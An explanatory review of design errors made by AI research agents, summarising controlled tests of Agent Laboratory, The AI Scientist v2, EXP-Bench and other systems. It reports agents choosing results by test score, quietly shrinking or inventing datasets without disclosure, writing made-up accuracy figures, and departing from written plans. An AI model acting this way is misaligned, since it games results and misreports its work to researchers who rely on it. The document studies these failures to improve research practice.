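# Experimental design errors by AI research agents, and whether written procedure prevents them

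## Research agents, their experiments and the errors that can spoil them

A research agent is a language model (a program of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude) that uses software tools to plan experiments, write and run the code, and report the results with little human help. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, count a system as a research agent if it, and not a human, selects the next action within at least one stage of research. An agent that only proposes hypotheses can therefore qualify. An AI-scientist system does everything from developing an idea to finishing a paper. Research agents usually study machine learning, because the experiments run entirely on a computer and other people can inspect the code, data and logs afterwards.

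### What happens in a run

The software that supplies a model's tools, memory, instructions and working loop is called a scaffold. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-documented example, The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. The user names a field. The model drafts research directions, each with a title, a rationale and an experimental plan, and drops any that are too similar to papers it finds in a literature database. Then it writes and runs code. In the version that starts without a human-written template, the experiments go through four stages: a first working implementation; the tuning of hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that are set before training rather than learned from data); the main research agenda; and ablations, which remove one component at a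 time to see what it contributed. The system builds a tree of code versions, and each stage after the first starts from the best performer of the previous one. After each experiment, the model writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal. It uses those notes and its plots to fill in a conference-paper template section by section, searches for citations over 20 rounds, and passes the paper to an automated reviewer.

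A run's trace is its full record, including every step, script, log and output. It holds far more than the paper does, and outsiders often never see it. Among the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues assessed, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a November study of how agents come up with ideas, describes AI scientists as having moved from demonstrations to systems whose papers go out for peer review. Inside the AI companies, agents do more research and humans supervise it more closely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, says the company now has an automated "research intern", its term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August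 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI put the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finish without human help at 46%.

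Anthropic, the maker of Claude, proposed its own measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to a Chinese news report on that post, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but ran none of the measured work entirely on its own. Claude models produced the ratings behind these percentages, so the figures are best read as rough.

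### Training, validation and test data

Most machine-learning experiments aim to measure how well a method will work on new data. To do this, researchers split their data into three parts. They train the model on the training set. During development, they use the validation set, which is kept out of training, to choose between versions of the method, e.g. which learning rate to keep or when to stop training. They use the test set only once, at the end, for a final measurement.

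A separate test set is needed even though the model was not trained on the validation data, because choosing a version by its validation score biases that score. The version with the best score is chosen partly for its quality and partly for its luck on those particular items, so its validation score is on average too high. The test score avoids this bias only as long as nobody has used it to choose anything. If someone changes the method after seeing the test score, the test set becomes another validation set, even if the paper still calls it a test set.

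In modelling competitions, the organisers guard against this by withholding the test data until the contest ends. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, point out that ordinary research lacks this safeguard, because the researcher has the entire dataset while building the model. A research agent with all the data in its working directory is in the same position, and it can try versions much faster than a person can. Some scaffolds restore the safeguard. Sakana AI's newer system, presented by Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) in *The Agentic Scientist*, uses one program to score candidates during the search and can run a separate one on the selected candidate afterwards. When an agent drafts the task, a judge model must verify that the two programs share no data.

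### The design errors

A design error is a flaw in what an experiment compares, measures or concludes. Even if the code runs as intended, the result does not support the claim.

Leakage is the most thoroughly studied error. It occurs when information from the evaluation data reaches the method, so that the score overstates how well the method works on new data. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* compares it to teaching to the test or, worse, giving away the answers before an exam. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types. Four come from failing to keep training and test data apart: having no test set, preparing both sets together (for example, filling gaps in the training data with averages over the whole dataset), picking input variables by their performance on the whole dataset, and leaving duplicates on both sides of the split. A fifth is using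 an input that the model should not have, as when a study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. In the other three, the test set does not match the claim. It may contain data from before the training period when the task is to predict the future, include other samples from the same patients when the claim is about new patients, or leave out the borderline cases that are hardest to diagnose. Earlier work did not count the last of these, sampling bias, as leakage, but Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it inflates scores in the same way.

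An unexplained hyperparameter is a setting that appears in a paper without a reason, such as a learning rate of 0.0003 for the new method. The value may be good, but a reader cannot tell whether it was chosen on the validation set, taken from an earlier publication, picked arbitrarily, or chosen by repeatedly checking the test score. If it was chosen by checking the test score, the result is much less reliable.

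An agent may make errors with baselines, the existing methods a new one is compared with. It may try forty settings for its own method but run the baseline once with default settings. It may also choose an old or weak baseline, or none. In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) call undertuning the baseline "nerfing" and choosing a weak one "baseline hacking". They cite a finding that 79% of papers in which machine learning beat numerical solvers for partial differential equations had used a weak baseline. They recommend tuning both methods a "similar amount", but concede that it is hard to say what that means in practice.

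A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing methods, and a metric is the formula that turns the answers into a score. A bad choice of either can make a result meaningless. If 5% of patients in a dataset have a disease, a program that always answers "healthy" is 95% accurate but detects none of the cases. If a benchmark is too easy, every method scores near the maximum, so the scores can't show which method is better.

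Another error is running each method too few times. Chance usually affects both training, through the model's random starting values and the order of the data, and the text that language models generate. Leech and colleagues note that the gap between the highest and lowest of ten runs can reach 10% on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. A one-point lead from one run per method is therefore no evidence that the leading method is better.

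Post-hoc selection means trying many versions and reporting the one with the best test result as if it were the only one tried. The versions can differ in substance or only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run. Leech and colleagues mention a 1.82% gain on the image benchmark ImageNet that came only from keeping the best of 10,000 seeds.

Finally, an agent can overclaim when it writes up its results. It might test a method on one small image dataset and conclude that it "improves generalisation", or leave out the two datasets on which the method lost. This is the only one of these errors that an honest rewrite can fix without a new experiment. Leech and colleagues consider the argument that full and correct reporting would fix most of the others too, since a reader who knows that forty versions failed can discount the forty-first. They are not entirely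 convinced, because supplementary material can run to hundreds of pages that few readers could sensibly analyse.

### Coding faults and invented results

Two other kinds of failure also produce wrong papers but need different remedies. In a coding fault, the program doesn't do what the agent planned. For example, the agent meant to train for ten rounds, but the loop stops after one. An invented result is a number or citation that the agent made up. Yamada and colleagues include all these kinds in their list of The AI Scientist's common failures: a lack of deep methodological rigour, incorrect implementations of the main idea, errors in experimental code, and inaccurate citations. Leech and colleagues also exclude fabrication from their definition of a questionable practice and cover it only for completeness.

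The distinction matters because each kind of error requires a different check. Rerunning the code exposes an invented number. Comparing the code with the plan, or testing it on a case with a known answer, exposes a coding fault. None of these checks reveals a design error. Anyone who reruns an experiment with leakage gets a similarly inflated score, or an identical one if the random seed is fixed.

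A design error can also be a coding fault. For example, an agent's plan may say to split the data first, while its script computes averages before the split. The resulting leak has the same effect on the score whether the mistake is in the plan or the code. Design errors also overlap with reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. An agent that trains on the test questions both leaks data and games its score.

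### How selection makes a gain out of nothing

Post-hoc selection deserves a worked example, since each step in it can look innocent. Suppose an agent writes twenty versions of a classifier and none is better than any other. Each has a true accuracy of 70%, which is the share it would get right on an endless supply of new items. The agent scores all twenty on the same 1,000 test items. Chance pushes each score a little above or below the truth, and the typical size of that deviation, the standard error, is

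√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0145,

or about 1.45 percentage points. One version with one score would land between 68.5% and 71.5% about two times in three. But the agent keeps the best of twenty. The highest of twenty independent draws from a bell curve lies on average about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, and 1.87 × 1.45 is about 2.7. The paper therefore reports about 72.7%. If the agent also ran a baseline once, and that baseline has a true accuracy of 70% too, the paper has on average a gain of 2.7 points to show, all of it luck. On 1,000 fresh items the winning version would average 70% again.

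Adding an error bar to the winning score does not correct for having picked the highest of many scores. A 95% confidence interval is a range that misses the true value one time in twenty, and half of those misses are too high. If twenty independent versions all have a true score of 70%, the chance that the best one's interval lies entirely above 70% is roughly 40%.

The calculation assumes that the errors in the twenty scores are independent. In practice they are correlated, because versions of one method face the same test items and tend to fail on the same hard ones. If every pair of scores has correlation r, the average excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). The best version then averages about 71.9% at a correlation of 0.5 and about 71.2% at 0.8. More attempts increase the excess. The best of a hundred independent versions would average 73.6%, and an agent may be able to produce a hundred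 versions in one night.

Significance tests have the same problem. At the 5% level, a test gives a false positive in 5% of the cases where the null hypothesis (usually that there is no effect) is true. If a researcher runs twenty independent tests and every null hypothesis is true, the chance of no false positives is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%. Running many analyses and reporting the one that "worked" is called p-hacking. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. For twenty tests, this lowers it to 0.25% and brings the overall chance of a false positive back to about 5%, provided the researcher or agent counts every test.

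Many research agents work partly by this kind of search. The AI Scientist is designed to carry the best performer from each stage into the next, which is fine if the final number comes from data the search did not use.

Human researchers make these errors too. Kapoor and Narayanan found reviews from 17 fields that together documented leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024, the list on their Princeton University website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

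### Written procedure, and checks that go beyond it

The easiest remedy is to give the agent written instructions for doing research well. The shortest form is a rule in the prompt, such as "do not use test results to choose between versions". A checklist has items that the agent must confirm or answer. Several checklists for human scientists could serve as templates. Kapoor and Narayanan's "model info sheet" has 21 questions, and a researcher filling it in must give precise arguments that the model does not suffer from leakage. Ding and colleagues offer a reporting checklist for research agents that ties each disclosure to the failure it addresses. A skill file is a longer, reusable set of instructions that an agent loads for a certain type of task, such as "how to compare two classifiers". Required self-review is an instruction to reread one's own work for named errors before handing it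 in.

All of these are text, and they work only as far as the model acts on them. An agent can write "no leakage found" beneath a checklist item without having opened the relevant file. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge on the Princeton page that info sheets filled in by people cannot prevent false claims either, though they may make errors more apparent. They add that nobody can verify a sheet unless the analysis is reproducible.

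Other checks operate outside the working agent. A reviewer agent is a model that reads the finished paper and criticises it, as a conference referee would. It can miss errors that leave no sign in the paper. Kapoor and Narayanan reexamined prominent studies that predicted civil wars with machine learning and found leakage that, by their account, no one could have caught by reading the papers. An auditor agent has more evidence because it compares the paper's claims with the code, data and trace behind them. A gate is a check that the software enforces, so work cannot continue until the check is passed.

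Lange and colleagues' system has all three. An agent must turn each idea into a structured record with a falsifiable hypothesis, an ordered plan and criteria for success, and the software rejects records with missing fields. In every round of the writing phase, an audit agent works on a read-only copy of the files and flags numbers, comparisons or conclusions that overstate or contradict the evidence. An optional reviewer-style agent can ask for narrower claims. A software gate can check that a hypothesis is present, but deciding whether the experiment tests it fairly takes judgement, which this system leaves to another language model.

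### What would count as evidence

Testing whether a procedure works requires running the same model on the same tasks, with the same computing budget, once with the procedure and once without. Without this comparison, there is little evidence that the procedure works, even if it sounds sensible or an agent produced a good paper while following it. If the model also changes between runs, any difference in results could be due to either change. Ideally, a further set of runs uses an equally long text on some other subject, since a longer prompt can itself alter an agent's behaviour.

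An evaluation of whether written procedure prevents design errors should count the errors. Many evaluations of agents count finished tasks or average scores, which can mislead badly here. Leakage and post-hoc selection raise scores, so a rule that stopped both would make the agent look worse. The error count should come from the code and the trace, because an instruction against overfitting to the test set may change only what the agent writes about its conduct. The count also needs a denominator, because an agent that abandons half its projects will publish fewer errors without having become more careful. An evaluation of a reviewer or auditor agent should also report false alarms on sound work, since an agent that objects to every paper will catch every bad one.

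Such comparisons also need many runs, even to detect a large improvement. If a rule cut the share of an agent's runs that contain leakage from 30% to 15%, twenty runs without the rule and twenty with it would yield about six cases against three, a difference that chance easily produces. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 120 runs with the rule and 120 without it.

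## Controlled tests of Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, September 2025) tested two open-source AI-scientist systems for four design errors: poor choice of benchmark, leakage, misuse of metrics and post-hoc selection. Each error had its own experiment, in which a system that made the error would produce a measurably different result from one that did not.

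Agent Laboratory starts from a human's research idea. Language models in the roles of PhD student, postdoc and machine-learning engineer then review the literature, agree on a plan, prepare the data, run the experiments and write the report (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, *Agent Laboratory*, 2025). The AI Scientist v2 is the template-free version of Sakana AI's system. By default, it uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write code and GPT-4o for feedback (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, *The AI Scientist-v2*, 2025).

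Luo and colleagues kept the default models, except that they replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic was retiring in August 2025, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the code-writing model in The AI Scientist v2. GPT-4o and o3-mini date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The percentages below describe the two systems as they were when tested.

### An invented task

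Both systems had to write a classifier for symbolic pattern reasoning, a task that Luo and colleagues invented. Each item is a row of symbols built from a few shapes and colours, and the classifier must decide whether the row satisfies a rule. The rule might be that the row contains exactly two red squares. The system sees labelled rows but never the rule.

Luo and colleagues used an invented task, which made the results easier to interpret than a well-known benchmark would have. Language models are trained on text about popular datasets, and that text may show which ones are easy, what the best scores are and which metric other papers report. If a system then picked an easy dataset, nobody could tell whether it was selecting for a good score or following the custom of the field. The invented task had no customs to follow, and it let the researchers set the difficulty, the share of wrong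 labels and therefore the highest score a method could legitimately reach. The drawback is that the test is less realistic, since a system that would have followed good custom on a familiar problem had no chance to do so.

### Choosing datasets

For the benchmark experiment, Luo and colleagues built 20 datasets, each a version of the same task. Each was harder than the one before in exactly one respect, such as the number of different symbols, and no easier in any other. They grouped the datasets into five tiers of difficulty, gave each a random five-letter name and shuffled the list for every run. They also listed an invented "best earlier score" beside each name, with higher scores for easier datasets. The system had to choose four datasets and justify the choice.

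Agent Laboratory chose datasets mostly by their position in the list. Luo and colleagues started it 1,000 times and stopped each run after data preparation, because a pilot study had shown that the choice did not change later. It explicitly chose datasets in 945 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. There are 4,845 ways to pick four datasets from twenty, so chance can't explain this. With the earlier scores removed from the prompt, the figure was 79.6%. This did no harm in the experiment, because taking the first four from a shuffled list amounted to a random draw, and Agent Laboratory favoured neither easy nor hard datasets. Outside the experiment, lists are seldom in random order and may begin with the most popular or the oldest datasets.

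The AI Scientist v2 did choose easy datasets more often when its prompt included the earlier scores. Luo and colleagues had it generate 1,000 idea files, which contain its experimental plans, with the scores and 1,000 without. Only about a third of the files named any datasets, although the prompt asked for them. Without the scores, the dataset choices were spread fairly evenly over the five tiers, with 18.0% in the easiest. With the scores, 47.1% were in the easiest.

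That large shift came from the scores alone, but they were also the only information the system had. The dataset names were meaningless, so the system could not prefer easy datasets without the scores, and its only alternative to using them was to choose blindly. The instructions called for a method that works across different rule complexities, which favors choosing a spread of datasets, but they also asked for a justification of "how they align with your algorithm's strengths", which is close to an invitation to choose easy ones. The hardest tier still got 15.9% of the choices, more than either of the two tiers below it, so some of the idea files may have aimed for a spread.

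### A trap for leakage

The leakage experiment relied on wrong labels. Suppose each test item is labeled as satisfying a rule or not, and someone flips 20% of these labels at random. A classifier that has learned the rule perfectly will disagree with every flipped label, so it will score about 80%. Only the test labels themselves reveal which items were flipped, so a score well above 80% is a sign that test data reached the method.

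Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the validation and test sets, which put a ceiling of 80% or 70% on accuracy. In some runs they also flipped the same share of the training labels. This does not raise the ceiling, because random flips in one set cannot be used to predict those in another. The full dataset had 20,000 training items, 5,000 validation items and 10,000 test items. Each system did 20 runs, five in each of the four conditions. Luo and colleagues did not mention the noise in the prompt. They gave the ceiling as the best earlier score and asked the system to improve on it, which no honest method could do.

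Neither system peeked at the test data in any run, though some summaries of the work state the opposite. In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk from December 2025, Kasirzadeh (2025) says that AI scientists do peek at test data, and the claim also appears in the summary published with the talk. The paper does not support this claim. A few scores were above the ceiling, but Luo and colleagues examined those runs and found a different fault, described below.

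Finding no cases in 20 runs does not rule out leaks. Even if the trap caught every leak, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The trap would also miss some leaks, because a classifier has to be nearly perfect before leaked labels can raise its accuracy above the ceiling. In seven of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs, test accuracy was below 54%, barely better than chance. A leak that raised a classifier's accuracy from 55% to 70% would have gone undetected.

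Luo and colleagues also split the data before giving it to the systems, which removed one of the easiest ways to cause a leak. The AI Scientist v2 can make this error when it creates its own dataset. In April 2025, Yamada and colleagues described one of the system's papers, which had scored high enough for acceptance at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. When they inspected the paper's code, they found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. The two workshop reviews they published do not mention the overlap.

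### Shortened and made-up data

The scores above the ceiling came from runs where the system did not use the test set it was given. In one run, Agent Laboratory reported 71% where a perfect rule would average 70%. Its code showed that it had used only part of the dataset. Chance affects scores more on a smaller test set. A perfect rule would reach 71% less than one time in fifty on 10,000 items, but about one time in four on 1,000 items.

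In another run, Agent Laboratory made up its own dataset and scored 66%. That is below the ceiling, so the score alone would not have raised suspicion. According to the logs, the agent made up the data to speed up training or prototyping. Neither paper disclosed what had happened.

The AI Scientist v2 had five such runs out of 20. Its prompt included a script that loaded the full dataset, but the system drew a smaller sample or generated new data. One of these runs scored 80.3% against a ceiling of 80%, which is within the range of chance. The other four scored between 97% and 100%, far above ceilings of 70% and 80%. Some of the final papers did not mention the substitution. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026), a magazine article for which Shah gave an interview, makes the slightly stronger claim that both systems had apparently made up data at times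 while stating in the report that they had used the original dataset.

The program did produce the number, but for a different and usually easier problem than the one named in the paper, so the comparison with earlier scores is worthless. This isn't leakage, and strictly speaking the result isn't invented either, since rerunning the code would reproduce it.

It is less clear why the systems did this. Luo and colleagues blame internal feedback that favours quick, high-scoring solutions and does not enforce the intended procedure, but they did not test this explanation by changing the feedback. Agent Laboratory's instructions are another possible cause. Schmidgall and colleagues print the system's prompts, which repeatedly call for simple experiments and simple code. One recommends smaller code "so you do not run out of time", and the default settings include time limits of 120 and 600 seconds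 for running code. Such instructions could lead a model to cut down the data whether or not this raises the score, an explanation that better fits the made-up dataset that scored 66%.

The prompts also contained rules about honest reporting. Agent Laboratory's writing instructions allow only results from experiments the system has run and logged, and its data-preparation prompt requires an external dataset. The AI Scientist v2's figure-generation prompt forbids invented data and requires any plot based on synthetic data to go in the appendix. A paper can follow that last rule and still leave readers thinking that its main results come from the original dataset. Nobody ran the systems without these rules, so it is impossible to tell whether the rules prevented worse problems.

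### Choosing a metric

To test for misuse of metrics, Luo and colleagues needed two metrics that were equally reasonable. Existing ones rarely are. A researcher who predicts prices, for example, can measure the average error or the average squared error, but often has a good reason to prefer one of them. So they invented a pair. Shape-weighted accuracy counts each row in proportion to the number of different shapes in it, from one to four:

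shape-weighted accuracy = (shape counts of the correctly classified rows, added up) / (shape counts of all rows, added up).

Colour-weighted accuracy weights each row by its number of different colours. For example, a test set might have two rows, one with four shapes and one colour, the other with one shape and four colours. A classifier that gets only the first row right has a shape-weighted accuracy of 4/5 (80%) and a colour-weighted accuracy of 1/5 (20%).

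Luo and colleagues then made the two metrics disagree. In one condition, they flipped the labels of 30% of the test rows with four shapes, which lowers shape-weighted accuracy more. In the other, they did the same to rows with four colours, which lowers colour-weighted accuracy more. A simple classifier they built as a check scored 68.0% by shape and 71.5% by colour in the first condition, and 66.6% by shape and 61.6% by colour in the second. A system that chose its metric to make its results look better would report only the higher score. Each system did twenty runs in each condition, ten with the shape metric first in the prompt and ten with the colour metric first.

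Again, Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order of the list. When the shape metric came first, the system reported that metric alone in all 20 runs, including the ten in which that metric gave the worse score. The traces show that it chose the metric while planning, before it had any results. When the colour metric came first, it reported both metrics in 17 runs and only the shape metric in three. All three were in the condition where the shape metric gave the better score, but with ten runs per condition, a difference of three to none could easily be due to chance.

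The AI Scientist v2 reported both metrics in 22 of its 40 runs and only the shape metric in two. In the other 16 it reported neither, and instead used measures such as the training loss (the quantity that training minimises) or a metric it had devised itself. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of intentional misuse in either system, but they did find metric choices that the systems did not explain. A reader of the resulting paper would have trouble telling whether such a metric had been picked for its score.

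### Selecting on the test score

In the last experiment, Luo and colleagues directly tested post-hoc selection, which they call "positive result bias" in the abstract of the paper's NeurIPS listing. Both systems try several versions of an experiment and use a language model to decide which one to build on or report.

In Agent Laboratory, a model prompted to act as a professor rates each program from 0 to 1, and the software keeps the highest-rated programs. The model receives the research plan, the code and the program's output, including test accuracy if the program prints it. Another of the system's prompts includes a request for ideas on "how to improve generalization on the test set". In The AI Scientist v2, a model compares all the candidates and picks the best based on their metrics, how their training progressed and the quality of their plots. The metrics can include test scores.

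Luo and colleagues had the systems carry out 20 full research projects on a version of the task without wrong labels. From the logs of each project, they took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then made a second version of each set, reversing only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. They ran the selection step ten times on each version, which gave 200 selections per system with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones.

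A selection step that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates in both cases, apart from chance. The table gives each candidate's share of selections.

| Rank by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
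| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems used the test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 depended on them more. It never chose the worst-ranked candidate with the original scores, but chose it in almost half of the selections once that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory still favored the top-ranked candidate but chose it much less often than before. Each project appears ten times among the 200 selections, so the selections are not fully independent and the paper's p-values (below one in ten billion for both systems) overstate the certainty. The shifts are large enough that the conclusion does not depend on those p-values.

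A high test score is no reason to promote the candidate that did worst on everything else, although the reversed candidates are strange. A careful researcher who saw a method do best on the validation data and worst on the test data would suspect a bug and might well set the method aside, but should look for the bug first.

The experiment measures whether test scores affect the selection, but not how much selecting by test score inflates the results of an ordinary run. That inflation may be modest. If five versions all have a true accuracy of 80%, the best test score would average about half a point too high on 10,000 items and about one and a half points too high on 1,000.

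The AI Scientist v2 reruns the winner of each stage with three different random seeds, according to *Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*, a post on the blog codepointer. The reruns can reveal a version that won because of a lucky seed, but not one that happens to suit the particular test items, because all three use the same items. The post also describes a warning in the selection prompt against trusting validation loss too much, since candidates may have different training objectives. The warning is sensible, but it may lead the model to treat the test score as a safer guide.

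### Where a written rule could help

Post-hoc selection occurred because the software in both systems passes test scores to the model that makes the selection. Telling the coding agent not to choose between versions by their test results would change little, because a separate model call, with its own prompt, makes that choice. The rule could go into that prompt instead, but Luo and colleagues did not try this, and the model would still receive the test scores. Changing the software to withhold the scores from that model until the search is over is more reliable.

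The model chose the datasets and metrics, so written instructions could in principle improve those choices. In the metric experiment, the prompt already listed test performance on the provided metrics as a submission requirement, but the two systems together reported both metrics in only 39 of 80 runs. There was no comparison without this instruction, so the requirement may have helped somewhat, but it was far from enough with these models. Newer models may follow such a requirement more closely.

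Shortened and made-up data probably has both causes. The model writes the code that replaces the dataset, and a rule against doing so might make it rarer. But the selection step then favours the candidate with the highest score, which will often be one with an easier dataset. The default settings of The AI Scientist v2 allow up to 12 candidates in each stage after the first. If a rule reduced replacement to one candidate in twenty, and candidates were independent, a stage with 12 would still have a 46% chance of containing at least one replaced dataset. A gate would suit this error better. Before selection, the software could count the test items, compare them with the originals, and reject any candidate that used different ones.

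## Wrong variables and unexplained hyperparameters in EXP-Bench and four attempted papers

An experiment can go wrong before it produces any results. To compare two methods, a researcher decides what to vary (the independent variables), what to measure (the dependent variables) and what to keep the same. If the new method also gets a bigger network or a better learning rate than the old one, nobody can tell which difference caused the gain. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, May 2025) tested agents on these decisions by asking them to rebuild published experiments.

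### Rebuilding published experiments

EXP-Bench has 461 tasks from 51 papers presented at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR in 2024. Kon and colleagues picked papers with many citations and popular code. A language model extracted a research question, a method and the expected result from each paper, and an agent then searched the paper's code for the scripts that produced that result. If the agent found them, the researchers' software ran them to confirm that they worked. A person then checked the finished tasks against the source, a step that eventually took about 20 minutes per paper.

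The agent being tested receives the question, a general description of the method, and the paper's code without the key scripts. It has 40 minutes to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and answer the question.

OpenAI's o3-mini, acting as judge, first searches the logs for forbidden shortcuts, such as opening the paper or making up data. It then compares the agent's design, code and conclusion with an answer key drawn from the paper, and calculates the share of required items each contains. A separate program tests whether the code runs in a clean environment.

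No combination of model and scaffold met more than 21% of the design criteria on average. The best overall, o3-mini in the OpenHands scaffold, scored 18.4% for design, 20.3% for code and 21.0% for conclusions. It got everything right, including code that ran, in about two (0.5%) of the 420 runs that reached the execution test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in about one run in 235, and the other five combinations never did.

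The design scores depended heavily on the scaffold. Amazon's Nova Pro met 18.2% of the design criteria in OpenHands but 0.1% in the other scaffold. Since the model was the same, a score that low probably means the agent hardly ever wrote down its design.

### Wrong variables and unrequested settings

Kon and colleagues also had a language model sort the agents' errors into types. Incomplete or misclassified variables made up about 16% of the design errors, and unrequested additions made up 7.6%. Both figures are shares of the errors found in the design phase, since the percentages in the full table add up to 100 within each phase of the experiment. They do not show how many runs had either fault, though the introduction's wording, "16.1% misclassified design variables", is easy to misread that way. The categories overlap, and omissions were more common. Missing variables accounted for 19.8%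 of design errors, and designs that named no variables at all accounted for another 13.1%.

For example, one task is to test how well a system that pools sensor data from several vehicles detects objects when the data on each vehicle's position and direction are slightly wrong. According to the answer key, the experiment should vary the position error, the rotation error and the way the system combines the data, while keeping the dataset and the model the same. An agent would make the first error if it left out the rotation error or listed the dataset as a variable.

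Kon and colleagues mention an agent that added a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, to a design that did not include one. Other agents added arbitrary hyperparameters. Such unrequested additions do little harm if every method in the comparison gets them, but they spoil the comparison if only one does.

### Whether the published design is a fair standard

A different design can be just as sound as the published one. In the vehicle task, the original script tests four levels of error, with position and rotation getting worse together. The agent's script tested all 16 combinations, which is arguably better because it can separate the two effects. (The agent failed anyway, because it wrote invented accuracy figures into the results files.)

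The answer key can also be wrong. In a speech-recognition task, the key lists the learning rate, the number of training rounds and the network's architecture as independent variables. But the instructions give approximate values for the first two and prescribe the third, and the task involves no comparison. An agent that correctly treated them as constants could lose marks. While building the benchmark, Kon and colleagues also found instructions that left out hyperparameters the answer required. They corrected this, but if any cases remained, the agent had to pick its own value, which the judge could count as an error.

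Still, some of the criteria are objective. A study of rotation errors, for example, has to vary rotation. The counts of missing variables are therefore more convincing than the 7.6% figure for unrequested additions, some of which may have been harmless or even useful. The benchmark would also give full marks to an agent that used a single random seed or a weak baseline if the published paper had done the same.

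*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) avoids the problem by leaving the design open. It takes five recent papers, keeps their datasets, baselines and scoring scripts, and removes the method each paper proposed. The agent can try anything and passes if it beats the baselines. An agent running GPT-5 did so in one of 15 runs. This test is fairer to unusual methods, but it does not show whether the agent's experiment was sound. The agent can also call the scoring script during the run, so it can choose between versions using the same score that decides whether it passes.

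### Four ideas and a written plan

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a system that wrote its own plan and then departed from it, whereas EXP-Bench agents had to guess a design that someone else had written. Six agents, all running Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated ideas, formed hypotheses, planned experiments, evaluated the output, revised failed projects and outlined the paper. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote and ran the experiments using Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4. The planning agent put the steps of the experiment in plan.md and general rules, such as saving progress and testing code before a full run, in agent.md.

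Three of four research ideas failed, and the fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

Unexplained hyperparameters appeared mostly when Claude Code built the baselines. It declared its own values in the code, with comments, instead of looking them up in the plan, and Trehan and Chopra found it hard to tell which conditions an experiment had run under. They added a configuration file, told the agent in agent.md to use it, and repeated the reference in every task prompt. The agent still sometimes overrode its instructions. Trehan and Chopra did not count how often this happened before or after the change, so the effect of the file is unknown.

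Claude Code also simplified methods when the code failed. One idea was to combine a learned model of an uncertain environment with a planner that searches a tree of possible actions. The training loop was so slow that it completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour, and the cloud service cut it off. Claude Code treated the slowness as a fault and replaced the tree search with actor-critic, a simpler standard method, so the experiment no longer tested the idea. The experiment could not have shown much anyway, because it used one random seed and a task so easy that neither the new method nor the baseline ever failed.

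In another project, the baseline was Dreamer, an established method that learns to act by practising inside its own model of the environment. Claude Code rewrote Dreamer in a different software library because it had been instructed to follow modern machine-learning practice. The rewritten version received zeros instead of the real rewards, so part of it learned nothing, and it performed 95% below published benchmarks. The system still tested the hypothesis against this baseline, which almost any working method would have beaten.

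The agent departed from the plan for several reasons. In long sessions, it lost track of earlier decisions. After an error, it tended to go back to libraries and methods it knew from training, even when the instructions ruled them out. It also had a time limit, and a simpler program that finishes looks like progress. Above all, the software never compared the running code with the plan. Agents likewise ignored written instructions in two six-day projects discussed later.

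The Dreamer project would have failed even if the agent had followed the plan, because the plan specified training on a fixed set of recordings, and Dreamer has to keep collecting new experience as it learns. The agent that evaluated the output afterwards identified both the missing tree search and the broken baseline. In the project that led to the accepted paper, however, a human had to point out degenerate results.

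That paper also departed from its original plan, with better reason. It was meant to detect jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training) by measuring how much the model's answers vary in meaning. When this failed, the revision agent changed the project into a study of why. The first new hypothesis was that the method does worse than simple baselines on a benchmark called JailbreakBench. This was hardly a prediction, since the failed test had used the same benchmark. The second hypothesis, that the method would also do worse on another benchmark, was a real test. The human reviewer complained that most of the baselines were simple. Weak baselines usually make a method look better, but this one did worse than even those, so the negative result still holds.

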